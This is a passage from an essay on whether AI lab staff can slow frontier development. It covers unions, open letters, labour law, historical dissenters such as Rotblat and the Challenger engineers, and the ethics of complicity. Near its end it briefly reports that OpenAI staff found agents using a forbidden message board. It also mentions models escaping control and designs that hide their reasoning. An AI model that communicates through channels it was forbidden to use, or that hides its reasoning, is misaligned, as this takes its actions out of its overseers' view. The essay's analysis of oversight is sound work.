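She argues that managers learn what employees think from a petition but can ignore it. Google lost no work when 560 people signed a letter, so it could wait for the argument to die down. During a strike, the company loses work every day until it responds.

But Liguori also gave a reason a strike might have failed. She said many colleagues agreed about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, but military AI in general was much more contested. Some accepted that the West had to defend itself against Russia and China. A strike demanding two binding limits might have drawn far more people than one demanding that Google leave military work altogether.

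DeepMind staff had asked for more than that in their union drive. They wanted Google to restore its pledge against weapons and surveillance tools, set up an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. On 5 May they wrote to management seeking recognition for two unions, which Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, says would be the first at any frontier lab. The unions would represent at least 1,000 people in London, according to Punto Informatico's *Dipendenti di Google DeepMind dicono No all'AI per uso militare*. Staff gave the company ten days to recognise the unions before they began a formal legal process, according to El Diario de Sonora's *Trabajadores de DeepMind exigen reconocimiento sindical y prohibición de usos militares* (2026).

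The right to refuse was the shrewdest of these demands. British law protects a strike only if it follows a formal ballot and the dispute is wholly or mainly about matters such as pay, conditions or the work people must do. A dispute over whether Google should sell to the Pentagon fits that definition poorly, but one over whether an engineer can be made to work on the Pentagon's systems fits it much better.

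### Two letters from the frontier labs

The most powerful staff threat at any frontier lab was the letter that brought Altman back to OpenAI in November 2023, in which nearly all the employees threatened to leave. Even Sutskever signed, though he had voted to fire Altman. Employees didn't risk unemployment, because Microsoft had offered to hire them, and Altman's return would also protect the value of their shares. Signing took little courage once hundreds of colleagues had signed.

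The staff used this power against directors who were trying to hold the chief executive to account. A similar threat aimed at stopping a training run would be harder to organise, because the signatories would be opposing their managers, might be reducing their own wealth, and would probably have no rival offering to hire them all.

"Pacing the Frontier", the letter that lab employees published on 28 July 2026, asked for far less. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI development, but did not ask any lab to slow down. The launch-day list saved by akrolsmir (2026) has 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total had reached 1,324 when the programmer Simon Willison wrote about the letter a few days later.

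Only a small share of the companies' staff had signed. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* includes Andrew Trask's estimate, based on LinkedIn headcounts, that about 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, or 4% across the three. LinkedIn headcounts are rough, and the letter had been out for only a day. Senior people signed at a much higher rate, among them Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

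The letter had management's support. Amodei signed it, and OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, which was easy because it required nothing of them. Mowshowitz thinks the organisers got about as much as they could, since a stronger text would have lost signatures. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the race to superintelligence, criticised it for "softpedaling" and for making a threat to human survival sound like an ordinary security problem. They could both be right, because more people will sign a mild request, but managers learn less from it about what the signatories would be prepared to do.

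John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works at the lab Thinking Machines, thought the letter useful because it "helps establish common knowledge", according to ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Many employees may already have been worried without knowing how many colleagues were too. They now knew of more than a thousand others, but 267 of the launch-day signatories were anonymous, which made it harder to know whom to approach.

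At least four of the letter's signatories had left their labs by the end of October. Jacob Coxon, Bilal Chughtai and Liguori resigned, and OpenAI fired Jasmine Wang. They did not act together after signing, and the letter contained no plan for doing so.

### What researchers have changed at OpenAI

Collective pressure has had clearer effects on what labs do in politics. *AI's rebellion phase* (Fried and Mills, 2026), an Axios report published on 2 October, describes a small group of elite researchers challenging executives and shaping policy at OpenAI and other labs. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, scrapped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Employees also said they had helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last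 minute, a California bill on independent audits.

These researchers had leverage because they were scarce. Competition for talent in 2025 had pushed pay packages for the most sought-after people into the hundreds of millions of dollars, and managers knew that rivals would hire these researchers immediately. The researchers had no union and, as far as anyone has reported, made no formal threat to strike.

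OpenAI gives a different explanation. A spokesperson told Axios that the company welcomed internal debate but based its policy positions on what it saw in its own technology and how quickly that technology was improving. Other sources said executives were also responding to safety incidents and a growing public backlash. Regulation had come to look inevitable, so the companies had reason to help write it. The researchers may have swayed a decision that was already close, particularly on Brockman's donation, which they had specifically attacked.

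None of these concessions slowed a model's development. Like OpenAI's retreat over its exit contract, they were easy for the company to make. Staff therefore have a better chance of influencing their employer's lobbying than of stopping a training run. Influence over lobbying is still worth having, because a law could eventually bind every lab at once. Wiblin has urged Anthropic's staff to use this kind of pressure against the company's draft federal bill. Under the draft, the government could halt training only through a single federal court, on evidence of an imminent threat. After heavy public criticism, Anthropic has said it will rewrite part of the draft, but apparently not this provision.

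### The case for an employee organisation

In November 2026 Scott Alexander argued on Astral Codex Ten that worried employees should organise. The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff was already supporting them and looking into ways to do more. Alexander thinks they could skip the usual fight for union recognition, because a lab would want to negotiate if a dozen top researchers threatened to walk out. They could call themselves a research council if "union" sounded too hostile.

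Such a group could demand that a lab meet a deadline for letting in the outside evaluators it promised. It could also ask how much computing power safety teams get, or press for fair treatment of colleagues accused of leaking. Alexander adds that staff who trust their managers also have reason to organise. A chief executive's promise is more believable if people inside the company can check whether it is kept and make trouble if it isn't.

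US law gives lab employees some help, but it is limited. Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), the Supreme Court ruled for seven workers whose employer had fired them for walking out of a freezing machine shop. They had no union and had made no formal demand beforehand.

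Labour activism by two or more workers is legally protected only if it relates to their interests as employees, so Alexander's claim that almost any of it counts is too broad. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court extended protection to some political appeals, such as criticism of a president's veto of a minimum-wage increase, but warned that the connection to employees' interests can become too remote. Demands about staffing, audits that affect employees' work and whistleblower protection could qualify. Alexander also suggests starting with recursive self-improvement because it would take researchers' jobs, an argument that might attract colleagues who don't fear extinction. But a strike for job security is legally safer than a strike to prevent a catastrophe, and Alexander accepts that the risk of everyone dying probably would not count as a working condition.

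The law generally protects a full strike, but not employees who stay at work and draw their pay while refusing only the tasks they dislike. Many AI researchers, though, would rather boycott one dangerous project than stop all their work, including safety research. If a team kept doing its other work but jointly refused to build a model whose reasoning people could not read, the lab might be free to fire them.

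The act does not cover supervisors, defined as people who use independent judgement to do things such as hire, discipline, assign or responsibly direct other employees in the employer's interest. The Supreme Court has also excluded managers who make and carry out company policy. Coverage depends on duties rather than job title, so a "research lead" who only gives technical advice may be covered, while one who assigns people to projects may not. The senior researchers whose departure would hurt a lab most are therefore the most likely to lack protection.

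An employer can also hire permanent replacements for workers who strike over pay or conditions, provided it has not broken labour law. The strikers legally remain employees and have a right to be recalled when suitable jobs open, though Alexander describes being replaced as being fired. He is right that a lab would struggle to replace dozens of frontier researchers at once, but people in more common jobs would be easier to replace.

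A union that wins majority support can force a company to bargain in good faith, though not to agree. The duty covers only pay, hours and other conditions of employment. In *First National Maintenance v. NLRB* (1981), the Supreme Court held that an employer did not have to bargain over closing part of its business for purely economic reasons, but did have to bargain over the effects on workers. A lab would probably argue that training a larger model is likewise a management decision. The union could still insist on discussing how the new model would affect its members' jobs.

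Enforcement is slow too. The workers Google fired over the Nimbus protests complained to the National Labor Relations Board in April 2024, and no outcome had been reported by late October 2026. A frontier lab could train several generations of models in that time.

### Agreements between staff at rival labs

Alexander's most ambitious idea is that staff could make deals their employers cannot. Suppose OpenAI told its researchers to build a looped transformer, a model that runs its working through the same layers repeatedly and so may write down less of its reasoning, and managers said Anthropic would build one first if OpenAI didn't. The OpenAI staff could ask their counterparts at Anthropic to promise to strike if Anthropic tried. If both groups made that promise, neither company could use the other as an excuse. Meta or the Chinese lab DeepSeek could still go ahead, but governments would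 have a deal to build on.

The proposal would let employees attempt a small conditional pause before their companies or governments had agreed to one. The hardest legal question it raises is about antitrust. Competing companies that agree to hold back a product may break antitrust law, but workers have more freedom because the Clayton Act of 1914 and later laws exempt ordinary union activity. In *United States v. Hutcheson* (1941), the Supreme Court held that the exemption covers unions that act in their own interest and do not combine with non-labour groups. In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), it held that a union can lose the exemption by agreeing with one set of employers to impose terms on others.

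It would therefore be legally safer for two staff groups to make a pact on their own, about their own working conditions. A pact about model designs would be riskier, and one that executives had privately encouraged would be riskier still. Alexander concedes that his example may be on the border of legality, but he thinks it would be worth trying because the publicity would help and a court case might outlast the race. Researchers who could lose their savings to legal fees may not want to take that risk.

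### Whose side would the staff take?

All these plans assume that enough employees want caution, and the evidence for that is weak. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories of the July letter, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The 96% of staff who didn't sign may have opposed the letter, missed it or feared for their jobs. The signatures don't show which, so anyone planning a strike against scaling has to allow for the possibility that most colleagues want to go faster.

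An organisation that represents all employees could make things worse. With so much of their wealth in company shares, employees might vote to release a model early, or back a chief executive against the board, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023. A voluntary group of worried researchers avoids this problem because it doesn't have to represent everyone, but it has fewer members and no right to make the company bargain.

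A strike would also probably hit the wrong labs first. In the July figures, Anthropic's staff were about five times as likely to sign as Google DeepMind's. If willingness to strike follows the same pattern, the company with the most worried employees would slow down while companies with less worried staff carried on. Deals between labs are meant to solve this, but they need organised staff at the labs where organising is hardest.

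Automation may also leave employees little time to organise. Alexander warns that AI could start to make researchers obsolete as early as 2027. If a training run needs 20 people, a strike by 15 will probably stop it, but if AI tools let five people do the same work, the five who stayed can continue the run.

Organisers therefore have good reason to use their bargaining power now to seek commitments that will outlast it. When Google's staff were hard to replace, they won a promise that the company would not build weapons. No one outside management could enforce the promise, and it lasted about seven years.

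## What do earlier dissenters in weapons work and engineering show?

Insiders objected to the atomic bomb, the hydrogen bomb and the last launch of the space shuttle Challenger. Archives have since opened and many of the people involved have testified under oath, so historians can trace what became of each objection in far more detail than they can for objections inside AI labs.

### Rotblat leaves without saying why

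Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, began work on an atomic bomb in Liverpool in 1939 because he feared that Germany would build one and thought only a rival bomb could deter Hitler from using it. In January 1944 he joined Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory of the Manhattan Project, which was building the American bomb. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 article, he recalled General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, saying at a dinner that March that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then American allies. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview* (1989), he said he decided to leave in October, when James Chadwick, the head of the British team, brought news that the Germans were not working on a bomb.

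When Rotblat asked to leave Los Alamos, the intelligence chief there showed Chadwick a thick dossier portraying him as a spy who planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland. Rotblat could disprove most of it from the dates. But he had broken a security rule by meeting someone in Santa Fe, although with Chadwick's permission, and he felt this made him vulnerable. The intelligence chief conceded that the dossier was worthless but forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving. Rotblat and Chadwick agreed to say that Rotblat was worried about his wife in Poland. On the train to New York, he lost a box containing all his research notes and letters. He sailed on Christmas Eve 1944.

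There is no sign that his departure slowed the bomb, which the project tested seven months later. His colleagues didn't know he had left in protest, so this was what Hirschman would call exit without voice, and it couldn't inspire anyone to follow him.

Rotblat's influence came later. He moved into medical physics, helped organise a travelling exhibition about nuclear energy, and worked with the philosopher Bertrand Russell to found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met privately from 1957. Historians often credit these meetings with helping to prepare the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests. Rotblat and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it was clear the Germans would fail to build a bomb. That must have added to his moral authority,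 but other founders of the movement against nuclear weapons stayed on the project until the end of the war, so leaving early was not essential to gaining influence.

### Why the others stayed

Rotblat heard several explanations for staying on the project from colleagues who shared his doubts. Most often, they were curious whether their calculations were right and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others thought the bomb would save American lives and planned to argue about its future once there was peace. Some agreed with him but feared for their careers. He believed that most scientists on the project had no moral qualms. He was describing people he had disagreed with decades earlier, though he admitted that he might take part again in a similar war.

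Edward Teller (1945), a physicist at Los Alamos, wrote in the letter *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request* that he had worked on the bomb "because the problems interested me". He thought that no agreement could outlaw a decisive weapon, and that using the bomb in combat might convince the public that the next war would be fatal. He also argued that scientists had no special right to decide how to use the bomb just because they happened to have built it.

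Teller later told this story differently. He said that J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, had talked him out of circulating a petition against using the bomb, and that he was ashamed of giving in. He sometimes claimed to have opposed the bombing of Hiroshima. The historian Alex Wellerstein's *Martian Perspectives* (2012) contrasts that claim with the 1945 letter. People who stay in a project they have doubts about may not remember their reasons accurately, so letters from the time are better evidence than memoirs.

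### Two warnings that never reached the president

The Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago had finished most of its urgent work by 1945, so its scientists had time to think about what would happen next. A committee of seven, chaired by the Nobel laureate James Franck, completed a report on 11 June. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) accepted that they had no authority on national policy, but thought they had a duty to speak because they knew of a grave danger that almost nobody else had heard of. This is a good answer to Teller, since the public could not take responsibility for a weapon it didn't know existed.

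The Franck Report opposed a surprise atomic attack on Japan whether or not countries could agree to control nuclear weapons. If they could, a surprise attack would destroy the trust an agreement depended on, so the United States should first demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island. If they couldn't, revealing the bomb would start an arms race, and the United States would do better to delay that race while it built up a lead. The report estimated that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later, in August 1949. The argument for delay assumed that the Soviets could only guess about the bomb until the United States revealed it, but the physicist Klaus Fuchs was already spying for them at Los Alamos.

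Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. An aide to Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told him untruthfully that Stimson was away, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory, attached a note complaining that it ignored the lives the bomb might save. Nobody knows whether Stimson read the report. Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted most of it, remembered feeling that "a kind of soundproof wall" surrounded the scientists. A government committee had already recommended on 1 June that the United States use the bomb as soon as possible and without warning. On 16 June, a four-man scientific panel that included Compton told the government that it saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

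Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee, had helped start the project by drafting Albert Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt. Szilard (1945), in *A Petition to the President of the United States*, asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender after learning the terms in detail. The final version of 17 July carried 70 names including his own, though published counts vary because the signatures were spread over nine copies. Kirstein (2001), in *Manhattan Project Scientists and the Use of the Atomic Bomb*, points out that later writers often mistook this conditional request for total opposition. Colleagues at Oak Ridge, the project's site in Tennessee, wrote a version that also called for an explicit warning about a new weapon.

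Szilard sealed the signed petition in an envelope meant only for people authorised to open the president's mail, and gave it to Compton on 19 July. Compton passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, and Nichols to Groves, who held it until 1 August. The order to drop the bomb had gone to the air force on 25 July. Stimson's office then filed the petition because, according to a later official note, sending it to the White House would serve "no useful purpose", and Truman never saw it. Szilard had sent his objection through people who disagreed with it and could defeat it by delaying it.

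Compton could also claim that most of his scientists agreed with him. In July he had the chemist Farrington Daniels poll 150 of them. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, reported these votes:

| Preferred course | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way is most effective militarily | 23 | 15% |
| Give "a military demonstration in Japan", then another chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
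| Demonstrate it in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then offer a chance to surrender | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate it publicly but do not use it in the war | 16 | 11% |
| Keep it secret and do not use it in the war | 3 | 2% |

The most popular option was ambiguous. Some voters may have imagined an explosion over an empty bay, but officials often used "military demonstration" to mean bombing a real target. The poll therefore shows either that 85% of the scientists wanted something short of immediate full use, or that 61% would accept an attack on Japan. A survey of AI lab staff about "pacing" could be ambiguous in the same way.

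Sources disagree about whether officials retaliated against the signatories of Szilard's petition. *Groves Seeks Evidence* describes how Groves tried and failed to find grounds to charge Szilard under the Espionage Act. Officials later drew up lists that classed the other signatories as "important" or "not important" and recorded when many of them had left the project. Gene Dannen, who runs the online archive that reproduces the petition, infers that officials used the lists to retaliate. Kirstein finds evidence of surveillance but none of a purge. According to the museum's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), few signatories kept working on weapons, because many could not get a security clearance and others did not want to continue.

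The scientists had more influence once they could speak publicly. Members of Franck's circle founded the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1945, and their movement helped persuade Congress to put atomic energy under a civilian Atomic Energy Commission in 1946.

### Oppenheimer and the hydrogen bomb

Oppenheimer had told Teller that scientists should not meddle in politics, but by 1949 he could object officially as chair of the General Advisory Committee, which advised the new Atomic Energy Commission on scientific matters. After the Soviet atomic test, Teller and the commissioner Lewis Strauss pressed for a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, known as the Super, which would use an atomic bomb to ignite a far larger explosion.

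The eight members of the General Advisory Committee who met in October 1949 all opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. They gave the weapon a better than even chance of working within five years, according to Atomic Archive's *General Advisory Committee's Majority and Minority Reports on Building the H-Bomb* (1949). Oppenheimer and five others wrote that it "should never be produced", whatever the Soviets did. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called it "an evil thing considered in any light", but proposed inviting other countries to join a pledge not to build it. The first group wanted what would now be called a unilateral pause, while Fermi and Rabi were closer to a conditional one. Both groups said the United States could answer a Soviet hydrogen bomb with its existing atomic bombs. The members were not pacifists, and they also recommended more work on atomic weapons for the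 battlefield.

These advisers had nearly everything Szilard had lacked. They were early and well informed, and the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949* records that the commission passed their advice to Truman. They still lost. Senator Brien McMahon and the armed forces were pushing hard for the bomb, and days before the final decision Truman learned that Fuchs had confessed. History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb* says Truman complained of being "blitzed" by the military but seems to have had little doubt about what he would decide. On 31 January 1950 he announced that work would go ahead. The debate was secret, and The New York Review of Books notes that there was no public discussion at all, so the scientists could not appeal to voters beforehand.

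It is still debatable whether they were right. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested one of similar design in 1955. Herbert York, the first director of the weapons laboratory at Livermore, later concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee's opposition was basically right. But Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design the Soviet bomb, wrote that Soviet leaders would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. This is a serious objection to the hope that others would have followed America's example, but a weaker one to the committee's claim that America would have been safe without the weapon.

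The committee had also objected on technical grounds, but those objections no longer held after Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a much better design in 1951. Oppenheimer stopped opposing the work, and later called the design "technically so sweet" that nobody could argue with it. A researcher who opposes a project partly because it seems unlikely to work can expect to lose allies if it does.

In December 1953 the commission suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance. Nichols, who had handled Szilard's petition and was now the commission's general manager, sent him a list of charges. Most concerned his Communist friends and relatives in the 1930s and 1940s and false statements he made to security officers in 1943, but the list also included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. At the hearing the following spring, according to Time's *National Affairs*, the commission's lawyer made him concede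 that the 1949 statement opposed the whole programme, not just a crash effort. The hearing board found him loyal and discreet but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, partly because it found his conduct over the hydrogen bomb "disturbing". The commission, which Strauss now chaired, upheld the result four to one. Its majority cited his character and associations and did not rely on his conduct over the hydrogen bomb.

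Oppenheimer's dissent probably explains why he was investigated better than it explains why he lost his clearance. The commission had known about most of his Communist associations when it cleared him in 1947, so something else had probably changed by 1954. He had since made powerful enemies, Strauss above all, and his advice on weapons was one of the main reasons. But Rabi, who had called the bomb evil, kept his clearance and succeeded him as chairman of the advisory committee. Oppenheimer was vulnerable because he had also lied to security officers. Rotblat's visits to Santa Fe had made him vulnerable in a similar but lesser way. In 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, the US energy secretary cancelled the 1954 decision, citing a flawed process.

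### The night before Challenger

Roger Boisjoly was an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the sections of each booster. They stiffened in the cold, which could let hot gas escape. In July 1985, Boisjoly warned his managers in a memo that a failed seal could kill the crew. Air Mail's *Posing a Challenger* describes his months of increasingly desperate efforts to get them to act.

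On 27 January 1986, with freezing weather forecast for the next morning's launch, Thiokol's engineers had less than an hour to assemble their data for a conference call with NASA, according to GlobalSpec. They advised against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest earlier launch. Thiokol's managers backed them at first. NASA officials replied that the evidence about temperature was inconclusive, and Thiokol asked for a break. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued their case again, but the decision belonged to four managers. One of them told the head of engineering to "put on your management hat" (Michigan Public, 2026). The managers approved the launch. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the approval, so a vice-president in Utah signed it. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people aboard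 died.

Boisjoly later testified that the meeting had reversed the usual burden of proof. The contractor normally had to show that its rocket was safe to fly, but that night the engineers had to prove that it would fail. They couldn't, because no shuttle had ever flown in such cold. Under the normal rule, that lack of evidence would have been a reason to wait.

They also had stronger data than they managed to show. Their charts concentrated on flights with damaged seals, and one of those launches had been warm, so temperature seemed to matter little. The presidential commission that investigated the accident added the undamaged flights. It found damage on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above, and on all four of the colder ones. If seven damaged flights had been scattered at random among 24, the chance that they would include all four of the coldest is

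(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (24 × 23 × 22 × 21) ≈ 0.003,

or about 1 in 300. This slightly overstates the case, since the commission chose the dividing line afterwards, but it would have been much harder to call inconclusive.

The senior NASA officials who gave final approval had never heard about the objection. The commission learned of it when McDonald stood up at a closed session on 10 February and described the call, according to NASA's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*. After he and Boisjoly testified, Thiokol gave them lesser roles. After members of Congress protested, the company put McDonald in charge of redesigning the joint. Boisjoly, however, felt shut out by managers and colleagues, went on medical leave within months and never returned to his old work. A court dismissed his lawsuits against the company. The American Association for the Advancement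 of Science gave him a prize for his integrity, and he spent his later years lecturing on workplace ethics, according to the Online Ethics Center's *Roger Boisjoly*.

The testimony helped to keep the shuttle grounded for 32 months while engineers fixed the seals, but it did less to change NASA's habits. In 2003 managers turned down engineers' requests for pictures of possible damage to the shuttle Columbia, which then broke up on its way home, killing another seven people.

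### What gave an objection a chance

The Thiokol engineers objected last and had the lowest rank, yet they came closest to winning. NASA required the contractor's approval, and a senior NASA engineer said on the call that he would not launch against Thiokol's advice, so the company briefly had a veto. Oppenheimer's committee had a respected chairman and gave its advice three months before the decision, but Truman was free to ignore it. A right to block a decision can therefore be more useful than early access to the person making it. But the right helps only if whoever holds it can withstand pressure, and at Thiokol it belonged to the managers, not the engineers.

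Allies outside the organisation made the biggest difference to what happened after someone dissented. McDonald recovered his career because a presidential commission and Congress were watching his employer. Szilard's petition had more signatories than there were objectors at Thiokol, but no outside body could demand an answer on his behalf. Neither he nor Boisjoly had anything like the dissent procedures some government agencies now offer, which at least entitle the objector to a reply.

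### Where the comparison with AI labs fails

The Manhattan Project had a single employer, the state, which could threaten people with prison for talking. Most of its workers did not know that they were building a bomb. AI researchers can publish their fears, compare notes with friends at rival labs and find another job within weeks. This makes dissent much safer, but it also means that refusal does less to slow the technology, because a researcher who leaves one lab may end up advancing the same work at another. The Chicago scientists had to persuade only one president, while AI researchers who want the whole industry to slow down have to persuade several companies and probably more than one government.

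Teller's argument about authority is also weaker when applied to a company. In 1945 an elected government was fighting a war, and it was reasonable to think that physicists should not overrule it. AI executives have no comparable mandate, so an employee who resists them is not defying the voters.

The atomic bomb's critics mostly worried about how governments would use a weapon they could control, so Rotblat's colleagues could finish building it and argue about its use later. Officials who kept quiet about their doubts over Vietnam also hoped to have influence later. Postponing the argument makes less sense for a researcher who fears that a model might escape control during training or testing. The hydrogen bomb is a closer match, because the 1949 committee objected to developing it at all and warned that the only way to find out whether it worked was to build and test one.

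Challenger is probably the worst guide to arguments about extinction, though it is the most satisfying story. Boisjoly named a part, a mechanism and a temperature, and he had data from 24 flights. Waiting for a warmer day would have done NASA little harm. A researcher who puts the risk of human extinction at 10% has no earlier cases to count and cannot name a day on which it would be safe to continue. Thiokol could also have met the normal standard of proof by waiting for warmer weather, but if the burden were reversed for an AI lab and it had to prove its next model safe, it might have to stop for years. The case fits narrower warnings much better, such as the one OpenAI's staff could have pressed in May 2026 after they found agents using a forbidden message board.

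Some of these dissenters also look better because of how events turned out. If Challenger had flown safely, few people would remember Boisjoly, and his managers might have cited the launch as proof that he worried too much. The Franck committee correctly predicted an arms race, but it also feared the sudden destruction of American cities, which has not happened in more than 80 years. Historians still disagree about whether nuclear deterrence prevented it or the world was lucky.

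## Is it wrong to keep building something you think could kill everyone?

As far as anyone can tell, Joseph Rotblat did not slow the atomic bomb by leaving Los Alamos, but many people admire him for leaving. Others think a refusal that changes nothing only keeps the refuser's conscience clear. Philosophers have argued about this for 50 years, using examples that resemble the situation of a worried AI researcher.

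### A chemist who needs a job

In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a chemist called George, who has just finished his doctorate and can't find work. His health is poor, and his wife has to work to support the family, which is hard on their small children. An older chemist can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The older chemist isn't keen on them either, but says the laboratory will carry on with or without George. If George refuses, the job will go to a rival without scruples who will pursue the research more zealously.

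A utilitarian judges actions by how much good they do for everyone affected, and would tell George to take the job because his family would be better off and the weapons would arrive later. Williams thought this answer was wrong, and it also bothered him that a utilitarian would find it obvious. George has built his life around certain convictions. If he has to drop them whenever someone worse would take his place, other people's plans determine what he does. Williams called this an attack on George's integrity, meaning the link between his actions and his deepest commitments. Williams also rejected the idea that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do.

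Williams thought that integrity can be outweighed. In his companion example, a traveller named Jim can save 19 of 20 captives from a firing squad by shooting one of them himself, and Williams supposed that Jim probably should. Someone who agrees with Williams could therefore still work at an AI lab if enough lives clearly depended on it.

Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, can reply that George's integrity would be little comfort to the people killed by the rival's weapons. Fanatics have deep commitments too, so integrity alone can't show which commitments deserve protection. Peter Railton argued more subtly in the 1980s that a good consequentialist doesn't have to calculate the results of every act, and that she may do more good over a lifetime by becoming someone who would never make weapons. This justifies George's refusal, but only as a useful habit, and George probably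 thinks it is more than that.

AI researchers have a weaker excuse than George for two reasons. The utilitarian wants George to take the job because he would work slowly. A researcher who trains models as fast as anyone else can't use that defense, so she has to argue that she or her lab is more careful. George is also nearly destitute, whereas a frontier researcher can usually earn a good living elsewhere.

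### If I don't, someone else will

Jonathan Glover took the excuse that "someone else would do it anyway" more seriously than most moralists do. In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), he discussed Alexander Solzhenitsyn's view that a decent person may be unable to keep lies out of the world but can refuse to bring them in himself. Glover thought that anyone who always followed this rule might be putting his own purity ahead of other people's welfare. If a replacement would do exactly the same work, refusing has no direct effect on the result, but it may have side effects, for example if colleagues notice and begin to have doubts of their own.

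Exact replacement is rare at the frontier, though. Suppose a lab takes three months to replace a researcher and the newcomer gets 80% as much done. Over a year the lab gets the equivalent of 0.8 × 9 = 7.2 months of her work instead of 12, so her refusal withholds 4.8 months, or 40%. If the lab could replace a web developer within two weeks with someone just as good, his refusal would withhold only about 4%. And if the new researcher came from another frontier lab, that lab is now short of a researcher. The excuse is therefore weakest for the people whom labs pay most to keep, since an employer who offers someone hundreds of millions of dollars plainly doesn't believe that anyone else would be good enough.

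Glover also considered people who say their contribution is too small to matter. In his example, 100 villagers each have a bowl of 100 beans for lunch, and 100 bandits each used to steal one bowl. Now the bandits' consciences trouble them, so each takes one bean from every bowl instead. Nobody would notice the loss of one bean, but the whole village still goes hungry. Glover answered that the harm should be divided among the bandits, so one who takes a hundredth of 100 lunches has done as much damage as one who takes a whole lunch.

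If an AI lab raises the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, that is about 82 million expected deaths in a world of 8.2 billion people. The same equal division among 5,300 employees, roughly the size of Anthropic, gives more than 15,000 expected deaths each. The one-point figure is invented, and equal shares are crude. If the lab instead lowers the chance of extinction by one point, each employee can claim credit for saving as many people.

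Dividing up the harm doesn't fully deal with replaceability. Even if each of a thousand researchers can truthfully say that someone else would have taken their place, it doesn't follow that nobody is responsible for the model. Derek Parfit concluded in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no difference by itself. This seems right, since a contract killer is still a murderer if his client had another killer ready. Replaceability reduces the good that refusing can do, but it is a much weaker defence for someone who has already done the work.

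### Degrees of complicity

More than a thousand Allied aircraft bombed Dresden in February 1945, and no single crew made a noticeable difference to the firestorm. In *Complicity* (2000), the legal philosopher Christopher Kutz argued that every crew member was still accountable for it, because each had intentionally taken part. On his view, anyone who intentionally does their part in a shared project is accountable for what the group does, however little they contribute.

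Lab employees clearly mean to do their part in building the next model, but none of them intends a catastrophe. The project they share is therefore building the model, and Kutz's principle can make them answerable for a wrong only if building it is wrong. So a critic can't use complicity to prove that a lab is reckless. But if the lab is reckless, Kutz's principle rules out the defence that "I only worked on the data".

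*On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), by Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, treats complicity as a real reason against acting, but one that stronger reasons can outweigh. Lepora had worked as a doctor for Médecins Sans Frontières, and the book discusses the refugee camps in Zaire after the Rwandan genocide of 1994. Men who had led the killing controlled many of the camps and took a share of the food. Some aid workers left, while others stayed because the refugees would have starved without aid. In Lepora and Goodin's account, how much blame a person deserves depends on how bad the wrong is, how central her contribution was, what she knew or should have known, and how far she shared the wrongdoers' purpose.

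Suppose a lab's scaling is reckless. A pretraining researcher, as Jacob Coxon was, would then be in the worst moral position, because the model would not exist without pretraining, few people can do it well, and its whole purpose is to make the model more capable. Lepora and Goodin might say the researcher is committing the wrong rather than being complicit in it, since they reserve "complicit" for people who help with somebody else's wrong.

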